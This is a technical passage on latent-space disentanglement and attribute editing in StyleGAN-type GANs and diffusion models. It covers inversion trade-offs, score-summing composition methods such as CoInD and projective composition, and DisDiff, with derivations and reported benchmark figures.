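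DCI and the FactorVAE score need an encoder, so Karras and colleagues devised two other measures. For *perceptual path length*, they pick a random point on a path between two codes, take a tiny step along it, and measure the perceptual distance between the two resulting images, divided by the step size squared. A low average means that images change smoothly. *Separability* tests how well a flat boundary in the code space divides images with an attribute from images without it, and lower is again better. These are their results on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs:

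| Generator | Codes measured | FID | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | w | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, with mapping network | w | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

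The mapping network improved sample quality and both measures of entanglement in W, even in a traditional generator. But z became far more entangled in that generator, which suggests that the mapping network does the warping, so W need not be warped.

During StyleGAN's training, path length rose slowly while FID kept falling, so Karras and colleagues concluded that the later improvements in FID had increased entanglement. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, added a training penalty for uneven responses to w. On faces, path length fell from 158.0 to 122.5 and FID barely changed (4.38 to 4.34). On cars, path length fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43.

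Rotating W changes neither measure. A good score therefore suggests that straight directions for the factors exist, but does not show which directions they are.

### Finding a direction to edit

Most editing methods look for a direction n and replace w with w + αn, where α sets the strength of the edit. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) finds n with labels. It generates 500,000 faces, scores them with an attribute classifier, and fits a flat boundary between the codes of high-scoring and low-scoring faces. n is the direction perpendicular to this boundary.

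*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions for editing without using labels. It samples many codes w and computes their principal components, the directions in which the codes vary most. A person then tries each component and names it. The second component mixed head rotation with gender, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation.

Shen and Zhou (2020) also skip the sampling in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*. The generator first multiplies a code by a weight matrix A, so a step of size α along a unit vector n changes the result by αAn. They choose the directions n that maximise the length of An, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. This takes under a second, but it favours factors with large effects, much as a large β drops factors that contribute little to the pixels. It failed to find a direction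 for eyeglasses in PGGAN, an older face GAN.

The finest controls are single style channels. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examined S, the space of all 9,088 channel scales in StyleGAN2. The DCI disentanglement score was 0.31 for z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for S. Size alone does not explain S's lead, although S has many more dimensions than W and Joshi and colleagues showed that extra latents can inflate this score. In a separate test, S scored 0.63 against 0.54 for W+, an extension of W with 9,216 dimensions in which each layer receives its own w.

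Wu and colleagues looked for the channels that control an attribute by comparing the average style of 10 to 30 example images with the average over all generated images, and finding the channels that differed most consistently. They found at least one clean channel for 16 of the 26 attributes they tested. Editing gender, grey hair and lipstick through these channels changed other attributes less than editing them with GANSpace or InterFaceGAN, at every strength tested.

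Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own channel, but no single channel controlled "young". Age in a portrait is largely a combination of such signs, and someone editing individual channels can choose which ones to change.

### Why ageing a face adds glasses

When InterFaceGAN moved 2,000 StyleGAN faces along its age direction in W, the classifier's age score rose by 0.54 on average, but its glasses score also rose by 0.20. Gender hardly changed (0.03). Unintended changes were larger in z, where the glasses direction raised glasses by 0.40, age by 0.37 and gender by 0.24. In PGGAN, which has no mapping network, the glasses direction changed gender more than it changed glasses (0.37 against 0.24).

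The correlations between attributes likely come from the training photographs. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), an earlier version of the InterFaceGAN work, reports a correlation of 0.49 between age and gender and 0.38 between age and eyeglasses. It traces the pattern to CelebA-HQ, where old men are more likely to wear glasses. A generator that reproduces such data accurately should draw more glasses on old faces, which helps it achieve a low FID. The correlation becomes leakage when editing one attribute also changes the other.

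Edits to images of things other than faces can also have unintended effects. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Their lipstick edit had little effect on male faces, probably because the data lacked men wearing lipstick.

Some of the measured leakage may come from the classifiers, which were trained on similarly biased photographs. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. They therefore measured changes in a classifier's raw output rather than its yes-or-no label, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

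InterFaceGAN uses projection to keep an edit to one attribute from changing another. Let n₁ and n₂ be unit vectors for glasses and age, with c = n₁·n₂. Replacing n₁ with n₁ - c n₂ gives a direction with no component along the age direction. Its component along the original glasses direction is 1 - c², so the edit keeps 75 per cent of its strength at c = 0.5 but only 19 per cent at c = 0.9. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) also warns that projection can weaken the wanted edit when attributes genuinely overlap. A larger step size α restores the strength but tends to turn the face into a different person.

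Projection worked in z. In W, the attribute directions were already nearly orthogonal, so projection changed them little, and making a face older still added glasses. Orthogonal directions therefore do not guarantee independent effects on the image. InterFaceGAN suggests that this may be because flat boundaries fit W's complicated distribution poorly.

Newer editors still change attributes they were not asked to change. In the comparisons of *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), three earlier methods, including the diffusion-based DiffAE, add glasses when they make a face older. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) shows a text-guided editor adding make-up to a man's face and altering his identity when asked for bangs. These failures are presented as arguments for each paper's own method, so they show that leakage persists but not how often it happens.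 Text prompts can also introduce stereotypes. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking for a woman to look like a "CEO" could produce a man's face.

### Finding a code for a real photograph

All these edits start from a code. A generated face already has one, but editing a photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it, a task called *inversion*. In the InterFaceGAN tests, adjusting a code step by step until the generator's output matched the photograph took about three minutes per image, while a separately trained encoder took less than 0.1 seconds.

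The 512 numbers of W are too few to reproduce every face. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) showed that the extended space W+ gives much better reconstructions, and that a code in W+ can even make a face generator reproduce a car. Such a code is unlikely to have a useful direction for age, so a close reconstruction does not show that the code holds the factors in their usual places.

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, called the resulting conflict the distortion-editability trade-off. Using the same kind of frozen generator, they trained a plain encoder that could use W+ freely and another, e4e, that had to stay near W. e4e starts with one w for all layers and gradually learns differences between layers, which a penalty keeps small. A second network learns to distinguish e4e's codes from the mapping network's outputs,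 and e4e learns to make them indistinguishable.

Tov and colleagues then showed 87 people pairs of images, one from each encoder, and asked which looked more realistic:

| Images | LPIPS, plain encoder | LPIPS, e4e | Preferred e4e's reconstruction | Preferred e4e's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

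People strongly preferred e4e's edits of faces, horses and cars. Its reconstructions were less accurate for faces and horses, but not measurably less accurate for cars.

For edited faces, FID did not match people's judgments. The plain encoder scored 62.46 and e4e scored 81.08, which would make e4e worse. Tov and colleagues point out that distortion also affects FID. If a program reconstructed every face perfectly but gave each man a realistic beard, FID would rise even though all the images would look real.

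In a further test, they edited a code, generated the image, encoded it again and reversed the edit. On faces, e4e's final code was an average distance of 22.3 from its starting code, against 54.7 for the plain encoder. Part of this gap may reflect scale, since e4e's codes vary much less between layers. Neither the test nor the survey checks for leakage, such as glasses appearing when a face is aged, and the resulting image can still look entirely realistic.

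Real photographs face this trade-off because their codes can lie outside the range used in training. StyleGAN trained only on codes from W, or on mixtures of a few of them. Tov and colleagues tested the effect of using other codes with a generated car. Edits to its original code worked well, but when they inverted the picture into W+ and applied the same edits, the car's shape warped. The inverted car looked nearly identical to the original before editing, so the code must have caused the difference. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found a similar instability for images unlike the training data. The generator could reproduce these images, but small changes to the recovered code badly distorted them.

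Wu and colleagues found the same conflict in S. When they searched for codes directly, S gave the closest reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W. Edits were most natural in W and least natural in S. The DCI score describes codes that the generator normally receives, which is why S could have the best score and still give the worst edits of inverted photographs.

### Putting the lost detail back

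One approach is to keep a small, editable code and carry the missing detail separately. *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (HFGI, 2021) treats inversion as lossy compression, in which a larger code reconstructs the photograph better but is harder to edit. It computes the detail missing from the first reconstruction, aligns that detail with the edited image, and feeds it to the generator as extra features. *The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024) also uses extra features and trains a second network to edit them.

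Both report better reconstruction and better edits. But the restored detail is outside the code whose directions people have named, as in the two-stage VAEs. Restoring detail also doesn't separate correlated attributes, and *AttDiff-GAN* found that HFGI was one of the methods that added unwanted glasses.

*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) changes the generator instead. The method finds the best code in W, holds it fixed, and briefly trains the generator until that code produces the photograph. A penalty limits changes to the images produced by other codes. LPIPS fell to 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a direct search in W+ and 0.4 for e4e. (Tov and colleagues' 0.23 for e4e comes from a different evaluation.) Roich and colleagues report that the edits also improved.

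This is the strongest evidence that StyleGAN's trade-off is avoidable, but avoiding it requires tuning a separate generator for each photograph or small group of photographs. The tuning also complicates attribution, because part of what makes the picture look like a particular person is now in the generator's weights, and no latent direction accounts for it.

A 2025 survey, *Image Inversion*, still lists balancing reconstruction, editability and computation as a challenge for GANs. Papers on new encoders, such as *MambaStyle* (2025), report results for all three.

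### The same conflict in diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow-matching models can also produce a code for a photograph by running the sampler backwards from the photograph to noise. Undoing a step exactly requires the velocity at the point where the step began, but that point is unknown. *FlowBypass* (2026) explains that inversion methods use the velocity at a point they already have, and that the errors accumulate. Suppose the velocity at x is x and each generation step has size 0.1, so it multiplies x by 1.1. The approximate reverse step multiplies by 0.9 instead of dividing by 1.1. After ten steps back and ten forward, a pixel value of 1 returns as 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

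More accurate arithmetic fixes the reconstruction but may not fix the edit. To edit, the model starts from the recovered noise and generates again with a new text prompt. The new prompt changes the velocities, so the path can drift from the original even in parts of the picture that should stay the same. *SteerFlow* (2026) argues that better inversion therefore cannot guarantee a faithful edit, and it adds a mask to protect the background.

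The recovered noise can also be unusual in the way that W+ codes are. *SSI-DM* (2026) adds a little noise to the photograph before inverting it, so that the recovered noise rebuilds the photograph but still looks Gaussian, like the noise on which the model trained. Adding more takes the rebuilt image further from the original, so the method uses an intermediate amount. SDEdit, an older method, has a similar trade-off. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) describes it as partly noising the photograph and then denoising it under the new prompt, with more noise allowing a stronger edit but making the result less faithful to the photograph.

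*Inverse-and-Edit* (2025) trains inversion and generation together, which is practical for models that need only a few steps. Its training rewards both faithful reconstruction and strong edits. FlowEdit avoids inversion. *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026) explains that, at each noise level, FlowEdit adds the same noise to the photograph and to the current edited version. It then computes one velocity with the old prompt and one with the new, and moves the edited version by the difference, so nothing changes where the two velocities agree.

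*h-Flow* (2026) reports that existing editing methods often struggle to combine fidelity with editability. When turning a meerkat into a lion, some replaced the whole scene, and others kept the layout but altered the folds of a blue towel. *h-Flow* says its own method "largely maintains" the towel.

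## Combining conditional diffusion models: when per-factor scores add up

If every training image has labels for its factors, a diffusion model can learn how each label changes the score, so there is no need to search a trained model for directions. One way to draw a green 4 is then to add the scores for "green" and "4". The sum is exact under one condition, which noise can break even when the factors are independent.

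### The sum rule

A conditional diffusion model receives labels along with the noisy image x and learns s(x|c), the score of noisy images that have label c. Training usually blanks out labels at random, so a single network learns the score given both labels, s(x|c₁,c₂), given either one, and given neither, s(x).

By Bayes' rule,

p(x|c₁,c₂) = p(x) p(c₁,c₂|x) / p(c₁,c₂)

Suppose the two labels are independent given the noisy image, so that p(c₁,c₂|x) = p(c₁|x) p(c₂|x). Bayes' rule also turns each p(cᵢ|x) into p(x|cᵢ) p(cᵢ) / p(x). Now take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x. The terms p(c₁), p(c₂) and p(c₁,c₂) do not depend on x, so they vanish, which leaves

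s(x|c₁,c₂) = s(x|c₁) + s(x|c₂) - s(x)

With more factors, the combined score is s(x) plus one difference, s(x|cᵢ) - s(x), for each factor. At every sampling step, each difference is the additive contribution attributed to its factor. Liu and colleagues proposed sampling this way in 2022. Increasing a difference's weight strengthens that factor, and subtracting the difference for "pink" makes pink digits less likely. DisDiff, a later method, learns the terms of a similar sum without labels.

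Velocities follow the same rule when the noise is Gaussian. Each of the three velocities on the right-hand side contains the term z_t / t from the conversion formula. Two of these terms are added and one is subtracted, so one remains.

If the labels are dependent given x, the sum rule misses the true score by the gradient of

log [p(c₁,c₂|x) / (p(c₁|x) p(c₂|x))]

The sampler uses the score at every noise level, so the labels have to be independent given the noisy image at every level, not just in the clean data.

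### How noise ties independent factors together

Suppose a is the brightness of an object's paint and b is the brightness of the room's lighting, and the two vary independently. Increasing either one brightens the object's pixels. If a noisy picture shows a bright object, then the brighter the paint is, the dimmer the lighting is likely to be, so the two factors are negatively correlated given the picture.

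To calculate the size of this effect, let the noisy image be

x = a u + b w + noise

where a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and follow bell curves. The unit vectors u and w are the patterns that the two factors add to the pixels, r = u·w is their overlap, and the noise has variance s in each pixel. Given x, the log-probability of a and b is, up to a constant,

-(a² + b²)/2 - |x - a u - b w|² / (2s)

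Expanding the square and collecting the terms that are quadratic in a and b gives

-½ (1 + 1/s) [a² + b² + 2ab r/(1 + s)]

For a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and correlation ρ, the bracket would be a² + b² - 2ρab, so the correlation here is -r/(1 + s). It is -0.4 when r = 0.8 and s = 1, and 0 at every noise level when u and w are orthogonal.

The correlation makes the sum rule inaccurate. For a = b = 1, the true score at this noise level points towards u + w, but the rule's score points towards 0.81 (u + w), making both factors about 19 per cent too weak. The rule's target returns to u + w as the noise vanishes, but by then the sampler has taken many steps towards the wrong target.

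Yang and Fukumizu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, found the same effect in simulations. Two labels that were independent given the clean data became more and more dependent as they added noise. Their labels included some measurement error, which masks the dependence when the data are nearly clean. To address the dependence, they condition on one label at a time. The first term of their score represents c₁. The second represents c₂ given both the noisy image and c₁, and uses the model's estimate of the clean image given c₁.

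They tested this on drug design, where one dataset labels molecules with three energy properties and another with three measures of drug-likeness. No molecule has all six labels. The method met all six targets in 76.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 58.7 per cent for a version that treats the two groups as independent given the noisy molecule. Summing learned scores succeeded in less than 25 per cent of attempts.

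Yang and Fukumizu also blame dependence for the poor results of summed scores in their simulations, but dependence seems to explain only a small part of the error. With correlated labels, samples from summed scores were at a distance of 22.4 from the correct distribution, compared with 4.9 for another method that relies on the same independence assumption and 2.4 for that method's corrected version. With independent labels, the correction made almost no difference, yet samples from summed scores were still about ten times further from the correct distribution than those from either version of the other method. Errors in the learned scores may account for the rest.

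### Green fours and missing combinations

The sum rule can also fail because of the training data. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours, using three mixtures of digit and colour. In the first, all 100 combinations were equally common. In the second, half of the images of each digit were in two particular colours, and the rest were spread over the other eight. In the third, each digit appeared in only one or two colours, leaving 81 combinations unseen.

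They then requested particular combinations of digit and colour, either by giving the network both labels at once (*joint sampling*) or by using the sum rule (*summed sampling*). For the third mixture, they requested only unseen combinations. *Conformity* is the percentage of images in which a classifier finds both the requested digit and the requested colour.

| Combinations in training | Conformity, joint sampling | Conformity, summed sampling |
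|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All, but uneven | 99.98 | 86.10 |
| Some missing | 33.14 | 7.40 |

The second row is the clearest evidence of leakage. The network can draw every combination when it receives both labels, so the error comes from the single-factor scores. The score for "4" averages over the colours of the 4s in the training data. If half of those 4s are in two colours, the share for "4" also pushes the picture towards those colours. When Gaudi and colleagues asked for a 4 without specifying a colour, the colours had an entropy of only 1.71 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally common colours.

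Even with balanced data, summed sampling did slightly worse than joint sampling. Gaudi and colleagues conclude that the network failed to learn an independence that holds in the data. But the overlap example suggests that the independence may hold only for clean images, in which case even a perfectly trained network would show some of the gap.

### Training the scores to add up

CoInD makes the sum rule part of the training. For each training image it picks two factors at random and adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

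λ |s(x|cᵢ,cⱼ) - s(x|cᵢ) - s(x|cⱼ) + s(x)|²

The penalty is zero when the rule holds for that pair. Using one random pair per image keeps the computation from growing with the number of factors. However, every pair of factors can be independent without all the factors being independent together.

A small example from the paper shows how this can help with unseen combinations. Two factors each take the value -1 or +1, and the images for each combination form a round cluster around the matching point in the plane. The training data lack the combination (+1, +1), so all training images with the first factor at +1 are in the cluster around (1, -1), and all those with the second at +1 are in the cluster around (-1, 1). A standard model that adds the two scores puts its samples between these two clusters.

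If the sum rule holds for the three combinations in the training data, however, simple algebra gives the score of the fourth:

s(x|+,+) = s(x|+,-) + s(x|-,+) - s(x|-,-)

Its cluster is then correctly centred at (1, -1) + (-1, 1) - (-1, -1) = (1, 1). To achieve this, the model must learn a score for "first factor +1" that differs from the one in its training data, so the penalty and the usual loss conflict.

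The network can also bring the penalty to zero by ignoring all labels, which makes the four scores equal. On the digits with missing combinations, conformity rose with λ at first and then fell, because the model began to ignore the labels. A VAE fails in a similar way when β is too large.

Gaudi and colleagues tested CoInD on three datasets, and also used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on CelebA faces. For Shapes3D, they compared each picture with the one correct picture for that combination, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. For faces, they left smiling men out of the training data and measured FID against real photographs of smiling men. These are the results for summed sampling:

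| Data | Combinations in training | Conformity, standard | Conformity, CoInD | Image quality, standard | Image quality, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | All, equally common | 98.15 | 99.99 | | |
| Coloured digits | All, but uneven | 86.10 | 99.95 | | |
| Coloured digits | Some missing | 7.40 | 52.38 | | |
| Shapes3D | All | 83.75 | 95.31 | R² 0.94 | R² 0.98 |
| Shapes3D | Some missing | 51.56 | 91.10 | R² 0.86 | R² 0.97 |
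| CelebA | No smiling men | 10.55 | 8.79 | FID 95.41 | FID 43.76 |
| CelebA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No smiling men | 14.19 | 49.15 | FID 73.53 | FID 61.16 |

The penalty almost completely fixed the problem of uneven data and helped a great deal with missing combinations. The average for digits was 52.38, but some unseen combinations came out right more than 90 per cent of the time and others almost never. In some failures, the digit took its colour from a nearby combination that the model had seen.

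CelebA is the exception. Gaudi and colleagues write that CoInD beat the other methods on both measures, but its conformity with summed sampling was lower than the standard model's, and much lower than the 24.20 of a method that trains a separate model for each factor. More than nine in ten of CoInD's pictures failed the test. Faint smiles were part of the problem, and putting more weight on the smile made it more visible and raised conformity, with little change in FID. In the standard model, the same adjustment also added long hair and earrings, which went with smiling in the training data because every smiling person was a woman.

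Gaudi and colleagues found that image quality improved wherever they measured it. But FID against photographs of smiling men partly measures whether the samples look like men at all, so a model that generates the wrong people will score badly however sharp its images are. They report no FID for combinations that were in the training data, where any loss of ordinary image quality from the split would appear.

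A follow-up provides a hint of such a cost. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) left blond women out of CelebA. CoInD raised conformity from 41.33 to 85.43. They then trained a classifier on 20,000 generated faces to recognise blond hair. When the faces came from CoInD, accuracy on the classifier's worst group rose from 55.8 to 80.7 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 90.0 to 84.1 per cent. Gaudi and colleagues attribute the fall to a trade-off between fidelity and independence, which is possible, but they did not measure fidelity. Most people in CelebA are not blond, so a classifier that rarely predicts "blond" can have high overall accuracy, and the fall may be weak evidence about the quality of the pictures.

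Yang and Fukumizu object that the penalty can bias the score, since it enforces independence at noise levels where the true scores do not have it. In the overlap example, even a model with correct scores would have a nonzero penalty. The bias seems modest in practice. In their simulation with correlated labels, CoInD was at a distance of 2.7 from the correct distribution, close to the 2.4 of their best method, although CoInD had the advantage of training on complete labels. The need for those labels is a more serious limitation, as is the need to retrain whenever someone adds a new value, such as an eleventh colour.

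### Placing several objects in one scene

So far, each requested combination could have appeared in the training data. Suppose instead that every training picture contains exactly one object, and we want a picture with two. We derived the sum rule from p(x|c₁,c₂), the distribution of pictures with an object in both places, but the training distribution contains no such pictures. Bayes' rule therefore gives no reason to expect summing the scores to work, although it sometimes does.

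Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, define success differently. For each distribution pᵢ, we choose a function that extracts what we want to keep, such as the pixels around one location or the style of a painting. A new distribution is a *projective composition* if applying each function to it gives the same distribution as applying that function to the corresponding pᵢ. Scenes with two objects can satisfy this, because the lower-left corner looks as it does in one set of training pictures and the upper-right corner as it does in another. The definition does not guarantee that such a distribution exists.

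To reach it, they replace the unconditional score with the score of a *background* distribution p_b, which we are free to choose:

s_b(x) + Σ [sᵢ(x) - s_b(x)]

This works if the distributions are *factorized conditionals*. The pixels must divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each pᵢ and one for whatever is left over, and these groups must be independent of each other under the background distribution. Each pᵢ must match the background distribution outside its own group, and the pixels inside that group must be independent of the rest. One could then sample pᵢ by drawing a background picture and pasting independently drawn content into group i.

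Under these conditions, the terms for pixels outside group i cancel in the ratio pᵢ(x)/p_b(x), so the gradient of its logarithm, sᵢ - s_b, is zero at those pixels. No two factors have non-zero score differences at the same pixel, so their score differences are orthogonal. Adding them inserts each object without changing the others. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the same argument holds at every noise level. Bradley and colleagues proved that an ordinary diffusion sampler then produces the right distribution.

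In this case the two kinds of attribution agree, because removing a factor's share changes only that factor's pixels, returning them to the background.

Orthogonal differences are not enough, because the background itself also has to split into independent groups. Suppose two regions tend to be bright or dark together in the background, and one factor brightens the first region while the other acts only on the second. The two ratios can depend on separate pixels, but brightening the first region also makes a bright second region more likely. Chi and colleagues use a related idea in training by adding a penalty that favours orthogonal velocities.

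Bradley and colleagues tested the theory on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, by requesting up to nine objects at chosen locations:

- **Experiment A.** Each pᵢ contained one object at location i, and the background was an empty scene. This worked for several objects and then deteriorated. The conditions hold only approximately here, because objects cast shadows on each other and can block each other from view.
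- **Experiment B.** Each pᵢ was the same as in A, but the background was the unconditional distribution, with one object at a random location. This failed completely, and requests for many objects often produced none.
- **Experiment C.** Each pᵢ contained an object at location i and up to four others at random places, and the background was again unconditional, with one to five objects. This worked beyond the five objects seen in training, with visible flaws when the number was large.

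A and B differ only in the background. A simplified calculation suggests why B can produce an empty scene. Suppose a picture has one number per location, 1 for an object and 0 for none, and each pᵢ sets a single number to 1. If we combine all n distributions against an all-zero background, the most likely result is 1 at every location. If we combine them against the unconditional distribution, the most likely result with equal values everywhere is 1/n at every location. With nine locations, each value is 1/9, which is closer to no object than to one.

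C succeeds with an unconditional background because its scenes are cluttered. When a scene may contain several objects at random places, an object at one location gives little information about the other locations, so the groups of pixels are nearly independent. This may help explain why the unconditional background often works for text-to-image models, whose training pictures usually contain many objects.

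### When factors overlap in the pixels

Factorized conditionals can be relevant even to colour and style, which have no pixels of their own, because the groups need not be whole pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue channels, and on CLEVR's grey background a yellow object differs from its surroundings mainly in the blue channel. Yellow should therefore combine with colours that leave the blue channel close to the background, which Bradley and colleagues identify as blue, cyan and magenta. These three worked in their experiment, while brown, grey, green and red failed. In a simpler test with coloured squares, combining red with blue gave a picture with both squares, but combining red with yellow gave only the yellow square.

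A more general theorem covers factors that correspond to no set of pixels or channels. If some smooth, invertible map turns the images into features that are factorized conditionals, then the product

p_b(x) Π [pᵢ(x)/p_b(x)]

is a projective composition in those features. Nobody needs to know the map. Changing coordinates multiplies every density by the same factor, which cancels in each ratio and remains once, in front, as it should for a density. An oil painting of a particular dog could work for this reason, if style and subject are separate features in some unknown coordinates. Bradley and colleagues made such pictures with SDXL, a text-to-image model, and in another test combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat". Adding "photo of a dog" to "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, as one would expect when both prompts control the subject.

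However, the theorem describes the combined distribution without noise, and a diffusion sampler has to start from noise. In the overlap example, an invertible linear map recovers a and b from a clean picture in the plane of u and w, so they count as features and the theorem applies even when r = 0.8. But noise that is independent across pixels is not independent across a and b, and the summed scores at s = 1 point towards the wrong place. Bradley and colleagues proved that ordinary sampling remains correct if the map is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, because neither changes the distribution of Gaussian noise. In the example, this requires u and w to be orthogonal.

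When the data form separate clusters, an early sampling error can be permanent. In an example constructed by Bradley and colleagues, the combined distribution has four equally likely clusters without noise, but a small amount of noise moves nearly all the probability to two of them. Each distribution in the combination changes smoothly with the noise, so this jump doesn't appear in the separate models. An ordinary sampler rarely reached the other two clusters when the directions of the two factors had an overlap of about 0.71, but reached them only slightly less often than it should when the overlap was about 0.29.

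Samplers that work directly on the noise-free distribution can sometimes avoid the problem. In a small simulation with overlapping factors, the ordinary sampler failed, but Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly follows the score and adds a little noise, succeeded. According to the theory, a correct combined distribution exists for the overlapping colours in CLEVR, but even the more elaborate samplers that Bradley and colleagues tried could not draw from it.

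## DisDiff: one gradient field per factor

CoInD can make per-factor scores add up, but it needs images with a label for every factor. *DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the score of an existing diffusion model without any labels. It keeps that model frozen and trains two new networks to steer it. An encoder turns an image into N codes, and a decoder turns each code into a separate correction to the score, called a gradient field. A user can then switch off a field or replace a code with one from another image.

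### Steering a frozen model

DisDiff extends PDAE, a method from *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Pre-trained Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Zhang, Zhao and Lin, 2022) in which an encoder represents each image as a single code. A diffusion model given only a noisy image can predict only the average of the clean images that could have produced it. PDAE adds a second network that receives both the noisy image and the original image's code, and learns to supply the difference between that average and the original. This trains the encoder to store in the code the information that the noise destroyed.

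DisDiff uses N codes, z_1 to z_N, each a vector of 32 numbers. For each code the decoder outputs a field g_i(x, z_i), which has one component per pixel, like the score. A single network produces all the fields, and a learned marker tells it which code it is processing. The steered score is

s(x) + g_1(x, z_1) + ... + g_N(x, z_N)

Each field is meant to approximate s(x|z_i) - s(x), the contribution of one factor in the sum rule. A *reconstruction loss* trains the encoder and decoder together so that the whole sum predicts the noise in a noisy training image.

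In the main version, x is a compressed image from an autoencoder. The code released by Yang and colleagues trains this autoencoder first, then the diffusion model, and then DisDiff on top of both, all on the same dataset. The frozen model can therefore already generate images like those in the dataset before DisDiff learns any codes.

### Changing one code and no other

The reconstruction loss allows one code to hold every factor, so DisDiff adds a *disentangling loss*. For each training image, DisDiff picks a noise level and one code c, then estimates the clean image twice from the same noisy version. The frozen model makes the first estimate alone and the second with only the gradient field for c added. Both estimates use a single step because running the sampler to the end would take too long. The encoder then encodes both estimates.

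Let d_k be the distance between the two estimates' versions of code k. The *invariant loss* is

log(exp(d_1) + ... + exp(d_N)) - d_c

The invariant loss is low when code c changes much more than the others. The *variant loss* has the same form, but d_k becomes the amount by which field c brings code k closer to its value in the original image. If the original wall is red and the field for wall colour turns it green, the change could satisfy the invariant loss but not the variant loss.

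Neither loss requires leakage to be zero. If there are ten codes, and field c changes its own code by 5 and the others by 0, the invariant loss is about 0.06. If the field instead changes its own code by 6 and every other code by 1, the loss is the same, because it depends only on the differences between these distances. Yang and colleagues chose this form because minimising the distances directly was unstable.

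DisDiff also presents the losses as a way to minimise an upper bound on the mutual information between codes, but the proof has a gap. The bound requires a condition that the paper describes as "not yet applicable", so the method instead tries to make the images generated from a code match the real images with that code. To derive a loss for this, the paper drops a KL divergence from an expression and treats the remainder as an upper bound. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the remainder is a lower bound, and making it small does not guarantee that the full expression is small. Even a valid proof would not show that the losses separate the factors, because rotated codes that mix two factors can also have zero mutual information, so the support for the losses comes from experiments.

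### Noise makes the codes dependent

Yang and colleagues justify adding the fields on the grounds that the codes are independent given the clean image. This holds only because the encoder computes every code from that image, so fixing the image fixes all the codes. But the sampler has only a noisy image, and the sum rule requires the codes to be independent given that noisy image. In the earlier example of paint and lighting, with an overlap of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, even perfect codes for the two factors would have a correlation of -0.4 given the noisy image.

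*Enhanced Controllability of Diffusion Models via Feature Disentanglement and Realism-Enhanced Sampling Methods* (2023) argues that the same independence assumption causes unnatural results when a sampler combines prompts such as "a flower" and "a bird". It proposes a sampling rule without this assumption and reports more realistic combinations.

In DisDiff the error takes a different form, because the reconstruction loss trains the sum itself. The sum can be right while the individual fields are wrong. With paint a, lighting b, patterns u and w, and noise variance s, the score given both factors is

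(a u + b w - x) / s

Only the paint field receives a, so it must supply the term a u/s. If we switch off the lighting field, the model has to estimate the lighting from the noisy image, and for a given image, brighter paint implies dimmer lighting. The correct paint field would then contain (a/s)(u - 0.4 w). No single field can meet both requirements, so if the sum of the fields is correct, using the paint field alone gives the wrong result.

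Suppose the noisy image equals u, the average noisy image when a = 1 and b = 0. The frozen model is given neither factor, so it attributes some of the brightness to lighting and estimates b as 0.24. Once we specify a = 1, the estimate of b should fall to 0. But in the simplest solution for the sum, the paint field replaces only the frozen model's estimate of the paint and leaves b at 0.24. Asking for bright paint therefore leaks into the lighting and makes the room brighter too, even though both codes are perfect.

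The invariant loss does not correct this. It is lowest when specifying the paint leaves the estimated lighting unchanged, which is the error in this example. CoInD's penalty has a similar bias. The variant loss causes another problem when the factors are correlated in the data. Among celebrities, knowing a person's age helps predict whether they wear glasses, but the variant loss rises if the age field improves the estimate of the glasses code.

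### Factors that multiply

A sum of fields also works poorly for factors that interact. If the codes together determine the image, the best estimate given all of them is that image, regardless of the noisy version x. When the noise is very strong, x contains almost no information, so each field depends only on its own code. The fields can then sum to the right answer only if the image is a sum of one part per code.

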